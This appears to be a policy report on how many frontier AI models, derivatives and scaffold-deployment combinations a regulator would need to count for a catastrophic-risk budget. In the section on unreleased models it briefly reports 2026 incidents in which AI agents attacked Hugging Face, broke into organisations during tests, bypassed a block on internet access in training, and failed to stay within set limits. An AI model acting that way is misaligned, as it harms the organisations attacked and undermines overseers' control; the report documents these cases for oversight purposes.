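Given a rule for what counts, one can forecast how long the list will get. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database of notable models. A model counts as notable if it meets any of several criteria, such as more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million, more than a million monthly users or a state-of-the-art result. They left out 2024 because the database lags some months behind releases.

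Their method projects the total amount of computing and then divides it among models of different sizes:

1. The computing used for AI grows about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4 times) and the growth in the database (6.3 times), with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. Developers spend 40 percent of it on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.
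3. The largest training run of the year takes somewhere between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute.
4. The compute spent on each size class follows the historical pattern, in which models ten times larger get roughly ten times as much in total.
5. A program draws models at random from each size class until it has used up that class's compute, then counts the models above each threshold.

They ran the program 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the range that contains 90 percent of the runs.

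| Models released | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above $10^{26}$ FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The counts in the top two rows grow faster each year. At the median, 22 models cross the EU line in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so each model's equal share of a fixed budget would keep shrinking. The bottom row stays flat because the largest training run grows in step with total training compute. If the largest run takes 20 percent of the total, and the average model near the frontier takes 30 percent as much as the largest run, each such model takes 6 percent of the total. About 90 percent of the compute goes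 to models near the frontier, which is enough for 15 of them, however large the total becomes.

A threshold that moves with the largest run adds about 15 entries a year, a manageable number for budgeting, but it keeps the list short by dropping old models that may still be dangerous. A model from 2025 that could help somebody attack a power grid can still do so in 2028, when it may be a hundredth the size of the largest model. The medians in the bottom row add up to about 60 models that would have been near the frontier at some time in those four years. Kumar and Manning similarly write that the choice of threshold depends on whether risk comes from absolute compute or from distance to the frontier.

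### How far to trust the forecast

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 percent range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it sounds because they drew the historical patterns partly from those years. The method also gives 23 models above $10^{25}$ at the end of 2024, compared with Epoch's count of 24, but they had set that year's largest model to its actual size.

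Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above the higher threshold, $10^{26}$, by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24. It bases this on projections of investment, hardware prices and the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Epoch's conservative and aggressive scenarios give about 10 and 80, a much wider range than Kumar and Manning's. Both forecasts start from the same database, so their agreement is little evidence about models the database leaves out.

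Both teams acknowledge that those omissions make their forecasts too low. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2025, but only 156 met its criteria for notability. Its database covers models near the frontier well but misses many that are far below it. The EU's $10^{25}$ line was close to the frontier in 2023, but Kumar and Manning's median forecast is for three models above $10^{28}$ by the end of 2028. The line would then be a thousand times below the largest models, where the database's coverage is poor. If the database missed the same share of models above $10^{25}$ as it missed above $10^{23}$ in 2025, the 165 would correspond to about 340.

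Some effects work in the opposite direction. The EU does not regulate models that companies offer only elsewhere, such as in China, and Kumar and Manning were unsure whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. Both points concern which models the law covers, but a risk budget for catastrophes would have to include a dangerous model whether or not its developer sells it in Europe.

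When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, Epoch counted about 30 public models above $10^{25}$. By the middle of the year it counted 33, plus the 22 it could not rule out. That is nine more than at the end of 2024, roughly on course for Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 45 at the end of 2025. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass the EU threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it although experts and governments had urged an update. Tens of new models would be consistent with the median forecast of 32 for the year, but also with many other forecasts.

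### The official registers

Governments could determine how many frontier models exist, because developers have to report to them. The EU's notification system is the nearest equivalent to a reactor register for these models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing $10^{25}$ FLOP, or of learning that it will. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notification includes the compute estimate and the method behind it. The European Commission's *Article 52* page indicates that the Commission can act on its own initiative if it finds out about a model that nobody has reported.

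The notifications are confidential, and the Commission does not appear to have published how many it has received. The Act also requires the Commission to publish and maintain a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting intellectual property and confidential business information (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). Four searches in late 2026 found no such list, so an outsider could not tell whether the EU's register had 20 entries or 100.

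The public can see a different set of documents, the training-data summaries that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish, whether or not the model is dangerous. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed these summaries at the start of enforcement in August 2026 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab noted that OpenAI might not need one for Sol if Luna is the base model and the two don't differ significantly, but it could not tell whether that was so. Outsiders can't count OpenAI's entries without knowing which of its models come from the same training run.

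The Commission began to close these gaps on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries, and separate requests about safety and security to providers the Commission did not name. The number of companies missing a basic public document suggests that many providers were still outside the system a year after the duty began.

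The EU's register also omits some models by design. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. All 33 models on Epoch's list date from about August 2025 or earlier, and some are open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

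New York requires large developers to register from November 2026 under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). A register of developers is easy to keep complete, but it doesn't show how many models each company has. California has no register, but SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, so a reader could compile a list of deployed models from those reports. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This duty covers unreleased models, but the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

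### Models that nobody has released

Every count so far depends on what companies have made public. Epoch searched recent releases, leaderboards and popular downloads, so it would have missed any model a company had not disclosed. Epoch thinks the public probably knows about the largest models at any given time. Its count of 33 models includes one unreleased model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta had announced but was still training.

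Unreleased models include checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a developer saves regularly during training. The developer tests some of these. It may also keep internal versions that lack the public product's safeguards or have extra abilities, or finish a model and then hold it back. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News's *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026), and Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. A shelved model's weights still exist, so employees may still use them and a thief could still take them.

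One training run can leave hundreds of checkpoints, but they need not make the list unmanageable. The Commission's rule is that stages are not separate models, so the whole run is one entry. The developer's share of the risk budget must then cover everything it does with any version, including those without safeguards. An estimate based only on the public product would miss the most dangerous uses.

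The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of how much a list of released products would leave out. METR investigated OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's break-ins in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the Press Trust of India reported a later case at OpenAI in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The table also includes the behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

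| Company, and when (2026) | What happened | Who was running the model | Had the company released it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a test of hacking ability | Uncertain |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Claude models broke into three organisations | Evaluators, in misconfigured tests | Two were named models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5; one was internal |
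| OpenAI, September | An agent got past a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot | OpenAI, in a training run | No, this version was in training |
| OpenAI, reported in September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits set for it | OpenAI, in internal tests | No |

The table covers six models or versions. A list of released products would have missed at least three of them: Anthropic's internal model, the version in training and GPT-6.1 Astra. It might have missed more, since the Anthropic incidents date back to April and the company published its safety report on Mythos 5 only in June.

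All six models were being tested or trained, not used by customers, and developers often switch off safeguards at those stages to find out what a model can do. A regulator with a perfect list of products would have had some of these models on it, but would have been looking at the wrong use of them. The METR report also counted about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test, about 700 of which joined the attack, so one entry on a list of models can represent a great deal of activity.

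The table is a small and skewed sample. It omits a fourth hacking incident that Anthropic disclosed in September, and the probing of American government websites by OpenAI's agents. Developers watch their own tests closely and can trace what went wrong, whereas criminals who use public models have every reason to hide what they do. The table therefore can't show that unreleased models cause most of the harm, but it does show that they can break into real organisations before any release-based register would include them. Such a register therefore fails the completeness condition for a closed list.

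Both companies told the European Commission about the July incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. By October the Commission had sent both companies requests for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

Unreleased frontier models are hard to list mainly because the rules do not clearly require developers to report them. A training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP is expensive and takes planning, so a developer could register it before it starts, as reactor operators do. EU law comes close to requiring this. The European Commission says providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But the definition of a general-purpose model excludes research and prototype models before they reach the market, and internal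 use counts as reaching the market only if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer could argue that a model it uses only for hacking tests meets neither condition, even if the model breaks into somebody's network during a test.

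## Counting fine-tuned derivatives and copies of open-weight models

A developer knows about the models it keeps private, but once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can alter or share the model without telling the developer. Nobody keeps a full list of the resulting derivatives and copies. The closest to one is the public collection on Hugging Face, the largest of its kind, which held about 2.9 million models in mid-2026. Many of these are derivatives, and others are renamed copies.

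### How one model becomes many

The most familiar way to make a derivative is fine-tuning, in which someone downloads a parent model and continues its training on new examples, such as medical questions. The derivative's weights start as a copy of the parent's and change during training. A variant that takes less computation keeps the parent's weights fixed and trains a small file of adjustments, called an adapter, which works only with the parent. In both cases the derivative has one parent.

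Compression makes a model smaller. The most common form, quantization, rounds each weight to fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper computer and runs faster, usually with some loss of accuracy. The compressed model again has one parent and nearly the same abilities, but its weights differ from the parent's. A rule that treats different weights as different sources would count every rounded version as a new source.

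Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, such as averaging, without further training. These parent models may come from different developers. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a set of language models whose makers try to improve reasoning by merging alone.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student can inherit abilities from the teacher but no weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits the weights of an existing one, so a student trained from scratch has no parent in the paper's data. Other students start from the weights of a third model. DeepSeek, for example, made its smaller R1 models by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on answers from R1, which gave them much of their skill.

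A regulator who finds an unlisted model would want to know whose share of the risk budget it belongs to. A fine-tuned or compressed model comes from one model already on the list, and a merged model comes from several. A distilled model may derive from the model of a company that never released any weights, because distillation requires only the original model's answers.

### Three million public models

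*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped parent-child relationships across the 1.86 million models that Hugging Face hosted in mid-2025. Uploaders can tag a model with the name of its parent, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees.

The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains the original model and 146 derivatives, spread over five generations. Eighteen of the derivatives were made directly from the original, thirteen by compression and five by fine-tuning. IBM might easily have known about those eighteen, but the other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tuned models, which two outsiders made.

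Other family trees are far larger, and some are nearly 40 generations deep. The ten largest families grew along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If other families followed the same pattern, a regulator could eventually estimate an upper limit on the size of an old family, though not on the number of new families.

Even for one snapshot of one platform, the number of links between parent and child models depends on what the researcher counts. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuning links, but used 320,065 parent-child pairs when they compared licences. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), which appears to use the same snapshot, reports 3.02 million links, at least partly because it also includes merges, adapters and compressed versions.

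Laufer and colleagues left merges out of most of their analysis because a model with two parents does not fit into a tree. Merges were much rarer than other derivatives. If they become popular, the researchers think nearly all models on the platform could end up in a single connected family, so knowing a model's family would no longer distinguish it from most others.

Longpre and colleagues looked at use instead of ancestry, using weekly downloads from Hugging Face's internal logs between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted one download per user per day. Leaving out models with fewer than 200 total downloads reduced the set from 1.88 million models to 851,000, which accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads. They took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all, and paid trained annotators to check how each one came about.

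Those 2,875 models received almost half of all downloads. Models made by supervised fine-tuning received 21 percent of all downloads, models made by continuing a parent's original training received 16 percent, and compressed models received 4 percent. About 7 percent more went to models that had been altered two or more times. Compressed models' share of downloads has since risen, from 1.1 percent in 2023 to 12.2 percent in 2025, while merged models' share fell from 3.8 to 1.3 percent.

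Download counts are a poor guide to which derivatives a risk budget can leave out. A careless user is most likely to pick a popular model, but somebody planning an attack needs only one suitable model, popular or not. Listing only the few thousand popular models would also omit about a million models that had fewer than 200 downloads each but together probably had some 50 million.

Newer censuses show how fast the total is growing. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) collected its records in February, and *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) did so around midyear.

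| When | Public models on Hugging Face | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 1.86 million | Laufer and colleagues |
| August 2025 | 1.88 million | Longpre and colleagues |
| 3 February 2026 | 2,556,240 | *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* |
| Mid-2026 | 2,942,466 | *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* |

The total grew by more than half in about a year. Of the models in the latest census, 100,576 date from 2022 and 1,145,805 from 2025. The 2025 figure works out to about 3,100 new models a day, too many for any regulator to assess each one before somebody downloads it.

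A single model family can also grow too large for a register. According to Constellation Research's summary of a Hugging Face report, Alibaba's Qwen models have 151,448 derivatives and Google's models have 82,506. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, including the weeks between major releases. At that rate, the Qwen family gains about 66,000 to 77,000 derivatives a year.

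Most of these models could not cause a catastrophe. The platform also hosts image generators, speech recognisers and text classifiers, and the most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images. Half the downloads in 2025 were for models with no more than about 406 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. A regulator could therefore list only the descendants of models above some level of capability, instead of all three million models. The list would be much shorter, but the regulator would have to know what each model descends from.

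### What the censuses miss

The tag that names a model's parent on Hugging Face is optional, and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60 percent of models on the platform have no documented parentage. Horwitz's team had to inspect the largest families in their data by hand to fill in missing values, and Hugging Face once recruited volunteers to add missing tags.

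Compressed models have no standard label either. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found them by searching names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit". Its count would miss any compressed model whose uploader used none of the search terms.

Documentation also gets thinner from one generation to the next. In Laufer and colleagues' data, a parent's description page is on average about twice as long as its child's, and around 30 percent of derivatives have pages with wording typical of automatic generation. The mid-2026 census included an attempt to generate an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model, for models that others had reused. Completeness scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, and the metadata part averaged only 40 percent.

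Labels can also be wrong. In September 2024 a developer presented Reflection-70B as a breakthrough fine-tuned model, but other users compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims did not hold up. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two kinds of deception, in which someone either alters a stolen model and hides its origin or falsely claims to have made the parent of a successful model. An honest uploader can cause the same confusion by forgetting the tag or re-uploading someone else's file.

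These counts cover only models published on one platform. No census includes the derivatives that companies make by downloading a model and fine-tuning it on their own machines. Models on other sites such as GitHub are missing too, and so are deleted ones, because Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected their data. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface. The public doesn't see those derivatives either, but they are easier to handle because the developer keeps the weights and can count the derivatives and switch them off.

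Nobody seems to know how many private derivatives of open-weight models exist. The count of public derivatives is therefore a lower bound on the total, and there is no way to tell how far below the total it is.

### Recovering a model's ancestry

If labels are unreliable, a model's weights are the best evidence of its parent. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the fine-tuned model's weights remain much closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's.

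Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tested whether model weights can be used to recover family links. They used 25 family trees that they had built themselves, so they knew the correct answer. Joining the models with the closest weights recovered every link. Distance alone doesn't show which of two linked models is the parent, but other methods infer that from how the weights are distributed.

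Merged models also carry traces of their parents. The method in *modelDNA* samples some of a merged model's weights and finds the mixture of candidate parents that best reproduces them, which gives each parent's share of the merge. The paper also cites at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 in which signs of ancestry survived fine-tuning, merging or compression, and in some cases deliberate attempts to disguise the weights.

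Shang and colleagues test whether a child model descends from a claimed parent. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's, use the difference to build a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed, and check whether the child's knowledge and the changes together add up to the parent's. A true descendant must pass, so failing is stronger evidence against descent than passing is for it. The test assumes that an authority can obtain both sets of weights, through a court if necessary.

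An investigator who can only query a model has much less evidence. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, fingerprints language models using the fact that they are bad at choosing at random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks, including naming a random colour, naming a random city and flipping a coin, in four languages. Each model's fingerprint is how often it gave each answer.

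A test of ancestry covered 163 models that each had at least one relative in the set. It assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, the model with the most similar fingerprint. This was correct for 59.5 percent of the models, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. The method identified 83 percent of the GLM models but only 58 percent of the Llama models. It failed to sort all the models into clear family groups at once, so the evidence of ancestry comes mainly from each model's closest neighbours.

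Heavy further training can erase the traces of the original model. Nvidia made one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but that model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. The fingerprint of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was as close to that of an open Qwen model as two samples from the same model usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical result and does not accuse anyone of fraud.

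The same fingerprints are better at checking whether a service runs the model it advertises. Using all the questions, Bruckner's test accepted 7.3 percent of impostors and rejected 7.3 percent of genuine models. That is useful for auditing one supplier but far too inaccurate for searching a whole platform, because comparing one model with 2.9 million unrelated ones at that error rate would produce more than 200,000 false matches.

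A second study of one-word answers, *Forty Questions* (2026), covers 94 models, which is also a tiny fraction of those on the platform. Bruckner's test left out models that cannot answer without reasoning first, so it provides little evidence about some of the most capable ones.

Ogawa and colleagues tried to recover whole family trees of models without seeing the weights, assuming that an investigator can find out the probability a model assigns to any given text. Fine-tuning makes the training examples more probable, and later descendants inherit part of that increase. If a model assigns higher probabilities than its supposed parent to certain maths problems, but similar probabilities to other text, the parent is plausible. If the probabilities of several kinds of text have shifted, there are probably other models in between.

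The main method picked the right parent for 74 percent of models when the investigator had the actual training examples, and a simpler variant reached 84 percent. With only similar examples, the main method fell to 55.8 percent. Guessing that every model was a direct child of the original gave 31.7 percent. On the trees that began with Llama 3.1 8B, the largest starting model, the main method got 23.3 percent right without the training examples, worse than that simple guess.

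These cases were easy in several ways. Each tree had seven or nine models, all made by fine-tuning. The investigator knew the original model and the possible training tasks. Ogawa and colleagues also assume that no model in the tree is missing, which is close to assuming the complete list that a regulator is trying to make. If a grandchild's parent is private, the method has to attach the grandchild to some other model, because it can only choose from the models it has.

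That error matters less for a risk budget than for a licence dispute. A regulator who only wants to know that a model descends from Qwen doesn't need to identify every model in between. But the method can't reveal that a missing intermediate model exists, or that a hundred other models derive from it.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, look for a set of ancestors rather than a single parent. Their procedure finds the candidate most similar to the model being traced, tests whether the similarity is greater than chance would explain, and repeats until no remaining candidate passes the test. They designed it so that, with enough questions, the set includes all true ancestors among the candidates at least 95 percent of the time.

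One test of the procedure used 455 small language models from Hugging Face. When two of 50 candidates were ancestors, the procedure found both in 96 percent of cases and returned 2.1 candidates on average, so it rarely included a model that wasn't an ancestor. However, the two ancestors were a parent and a grandparent in a fine-tuning chain, so the test didn't show whether the procedure can find both parents of a merged model. The guarantee also applies only to ancestors included among the candidates.

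Other tests are small as well. *Witness Overlap* (2026), which tries to identify which of two related models descends from the other, tested its method outside language models on nine families with four fine-tuned members each. Results like these help an investigator who has a suspicious model and wants to know where it came from. The methods could also correct the labels on Hugging Face, since the platform has the files and could feasibly check each one against the weights of a few hundred well-known models. They cannot add unpublished models to the list, because a model has to be found before it can be fingerprinted.

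### Whether a copy is a new source

A copy of an open-weight model has the same abilities as the original. If the weights define a source, a million downloaded copies count as one entry, which is the simplest rule for a regulator to apply. Anyone can make a copy in minutes, so a list of copies would be out of date immediately.

One reason to count copies is that each may give another person the model. The developer of a closed model can refuse suspicious requests, ban an account or withdraw the model, but a developer can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. Each holder's risk is negligible, but as with other small sources, enough holders together could use up the whole risk budget.

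Copies of a model add to the total risk even if they aren't listed as separate sources. How much they add depends on how many people hold them, and a thousand copies in one company's data centre have only one operator. Some holders also add more risk than others. If only a handful of groups could use a model to build a weapon, the risk rises sharply when the first of them gets a copy and hardly at all when a student downloads it for homework. Accidents and petty crime probably increase more steadily with the number of users.

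Listing each model once, with a risk estimate that covers everyone who might hold a copy, therefore makes more sense than listing every copy. The developer would have to make that estimate before publishing the weights, because it can do little to lower the risk afterwards.

Nobody counts the running copies of open-weight models, so any figure for the number of holders is a guess. Downloads are the usual substitute. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, combines them with counts of derivatives to measure use. Download counts can be too high because automated software repeatedly fetches some models without using them. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a small old model that one popular program downloads whenever its developers test the program. The counts can also be too low because a person can copy a downloaded file to any number of machines.

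Many people download a model from someone other than its developer. By April 2026 the Darwin models had about 96,600 downloads, of which about 33,000 were from the developers' own pages. The other two-thirds were of copies that outsiders had compressed and uploaded. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. A developer that watched only its own page would badly underestimate how many people have its model.

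A model's name is not enough to tell which copy is running. Bruckner compared 34 cases in which two companies served a model under the same name. In ten cases, the two companies' answers differed more than those of some pairs of entirely different models. He also cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not fit the official weights. Compression or outdated files could explain such differences.

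A platform that recalls a model can delete its own copy, but not the ones people have downloaded. Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 and deleted its Hugging Face page in August 2024. Within a year, the model was again among the most popular on the platform. Longpre and colleagues' ranking of models uploaded in the year after the deletion includes two pages for it, one with "archive" in its name, with 2.4 and 1.1 percent of that group's downloads.

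Legal control also weakens. Google's licence for its Gemma models restricts how people may use them and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Laufer and colleagues found that when a Gemma derivative has a different licence from its parent, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes those restrictions. Overall, about 15 percent of derivatives had a different licence from their parents, mostly a less restrictive one. Some uploaders may have accepted a default, but later users cannot tell from the page that the original terms still apply.

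### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, so the EU has had to decide when an altered model counts as a new one and someone other than the original developer becomes its provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens when the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that it does if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

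A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it must use a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP as the threshold for a model with systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The European Commission expects modifiers to exceed the threshold only in exceptional cases. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the original developer later does to its own model, including fine-tuning, belongs to the same model, so the original developer never exceeds the threshold.

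A modifier that crosses the threshold generally has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the additional training data. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The rule works very well for keeping a register short. Copies, compressed versions and ordinary fine-tuned models create no entries, so the millions of models on Hugging Face hardly affect the count. A developer cannot turn one entry into two by training a model for a few more minutes. Anyone who does cross the threshold has enough money and hardware to be easy to find, so the regulator can hold them to a share of the risk budget.

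The rule is much less convincing as a way to decide which models are the same source of danger. If an open-weight model was trained with as much compute as Grok-3 ($4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP), a modifier could use up to $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP without being assumed to be a new provider. That is about seven times Epoch's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. A modifier who didn't know the original's compute would reach the threshold at $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is 46 times lower. The same change to the same model can therefore create a new provider or not, depending on whether the modifier knows how much compute the original used.

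Small steps can also add up. Suppose a model took $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train and four companies in turn each add $0.9 \times 10^{25}$. Each step is below a third of the original's compute, so none triggers the assumption, but the final model has had more than twice as much training compute as the first. Laufer and colleagues' deepest families have nearly 40 generations, so compute could accumulate this way even if most steps are tiny.

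Merging uses no training compute, so it never triggers the assumption, however capable the resulting model is. It is also unclear which parent model's compute a modifier should compare with. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute, and it may be the most dangerous change anyone can make to a capable open-weight model. The underlying test of significant change could still cover both cases, but somebody would first have to notice the model and then argue that the change was significant without a compute figure to support the claim.

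Under this rule, someone who modifies a model only slightly has none of a provider's duties, and the original developer cannot withdraw a model that is already on other people's computers. The EU's register could be complete by its own definition and still leave nobody responsible for the risk from most of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives, unless the regulator assigned that risk to Alibaba.

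## Counting scaffolds and deployments

Even a regulator who could trace every derivative to its developer would know only about weights. A model's capabilities also depend on its scaffold, the software around it, and the damage it can do depends on where it is deployed. If scaffolds and deployments change the risk much, the regulator has to count combinations of model, scaffold and deployment rather than models alone.

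### One model, two harnesses

A direct measurement of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the testers' usual word for scaffolds). ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

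The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the same day, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster.

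OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the finding.

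The result matters for a risk budget, even though skill at puzzle games is not a hazard, because developers decide which safeguards a model needs by testing what it can do. A test in the standard harness would have given less than two-thirds of the score that the same weights reached with different software around them.

### How much scaffolds matter in other tasks

Coding is closer to a real hazard, since hacking is largely writing and running code, and here the measurements disagree. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with one scaffold and 34 percent with another, GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 percent, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. Those gaps are much larger than the differences between the models under either scaffold.

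In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models attempted 642 coding tasks with several scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold had almost no effect on success. It explained 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a run solved its task, compared with 2.7 percent for the choice of model and 32 percent for the task itself. If about half of all runs succeed, 0.3 percent corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points between scaffolds. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested two models with three scaffolds on investment-banking work and found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large effect on running time.

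Part of the disagreement probably comes from which scaffolds the researchers compared. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared scaffolds that people built for coding, while HAL compared a coding scaffold with a general-purpose one. The strength of the model matters too. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that elaborate scaffolds generally help less as models improve, although not smoothly. Its explanation is that very weak models cannot use them and very strong ones hardly need them. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent on one coding benchmark, depending on the scaffold, while two later Claude models scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. Part of the later models' range may come from differences between the two.

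Astra is a clear exception to this trend. It was among the strongest models, yet the scaffold still moved its score by 37 points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results and 0.15 on one about using websites, though the second estimate was very uncertain. A regulator therefore cannot assume that scaffolds matter as much for, say, attacks on a power grid as they do for coding.

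For a risk budget, the best scaffold matters more than the average one, because a competent attacker will look for the best one. The number of tokens (word fragments) a scaffold uses also matters. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. An attacker with a fixed token budget could make about twice as many successful attempts with the first scaffold, even if both had the same benchmark score.

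### A million combinations

Suppose that 20 capable models are in use, that each works with any of 50 scaffolds, and that operators put the results to use in 1,000 settings, such as a hospital's billing office or a power company's control room. The number of combinations is

$$20 \times 50 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

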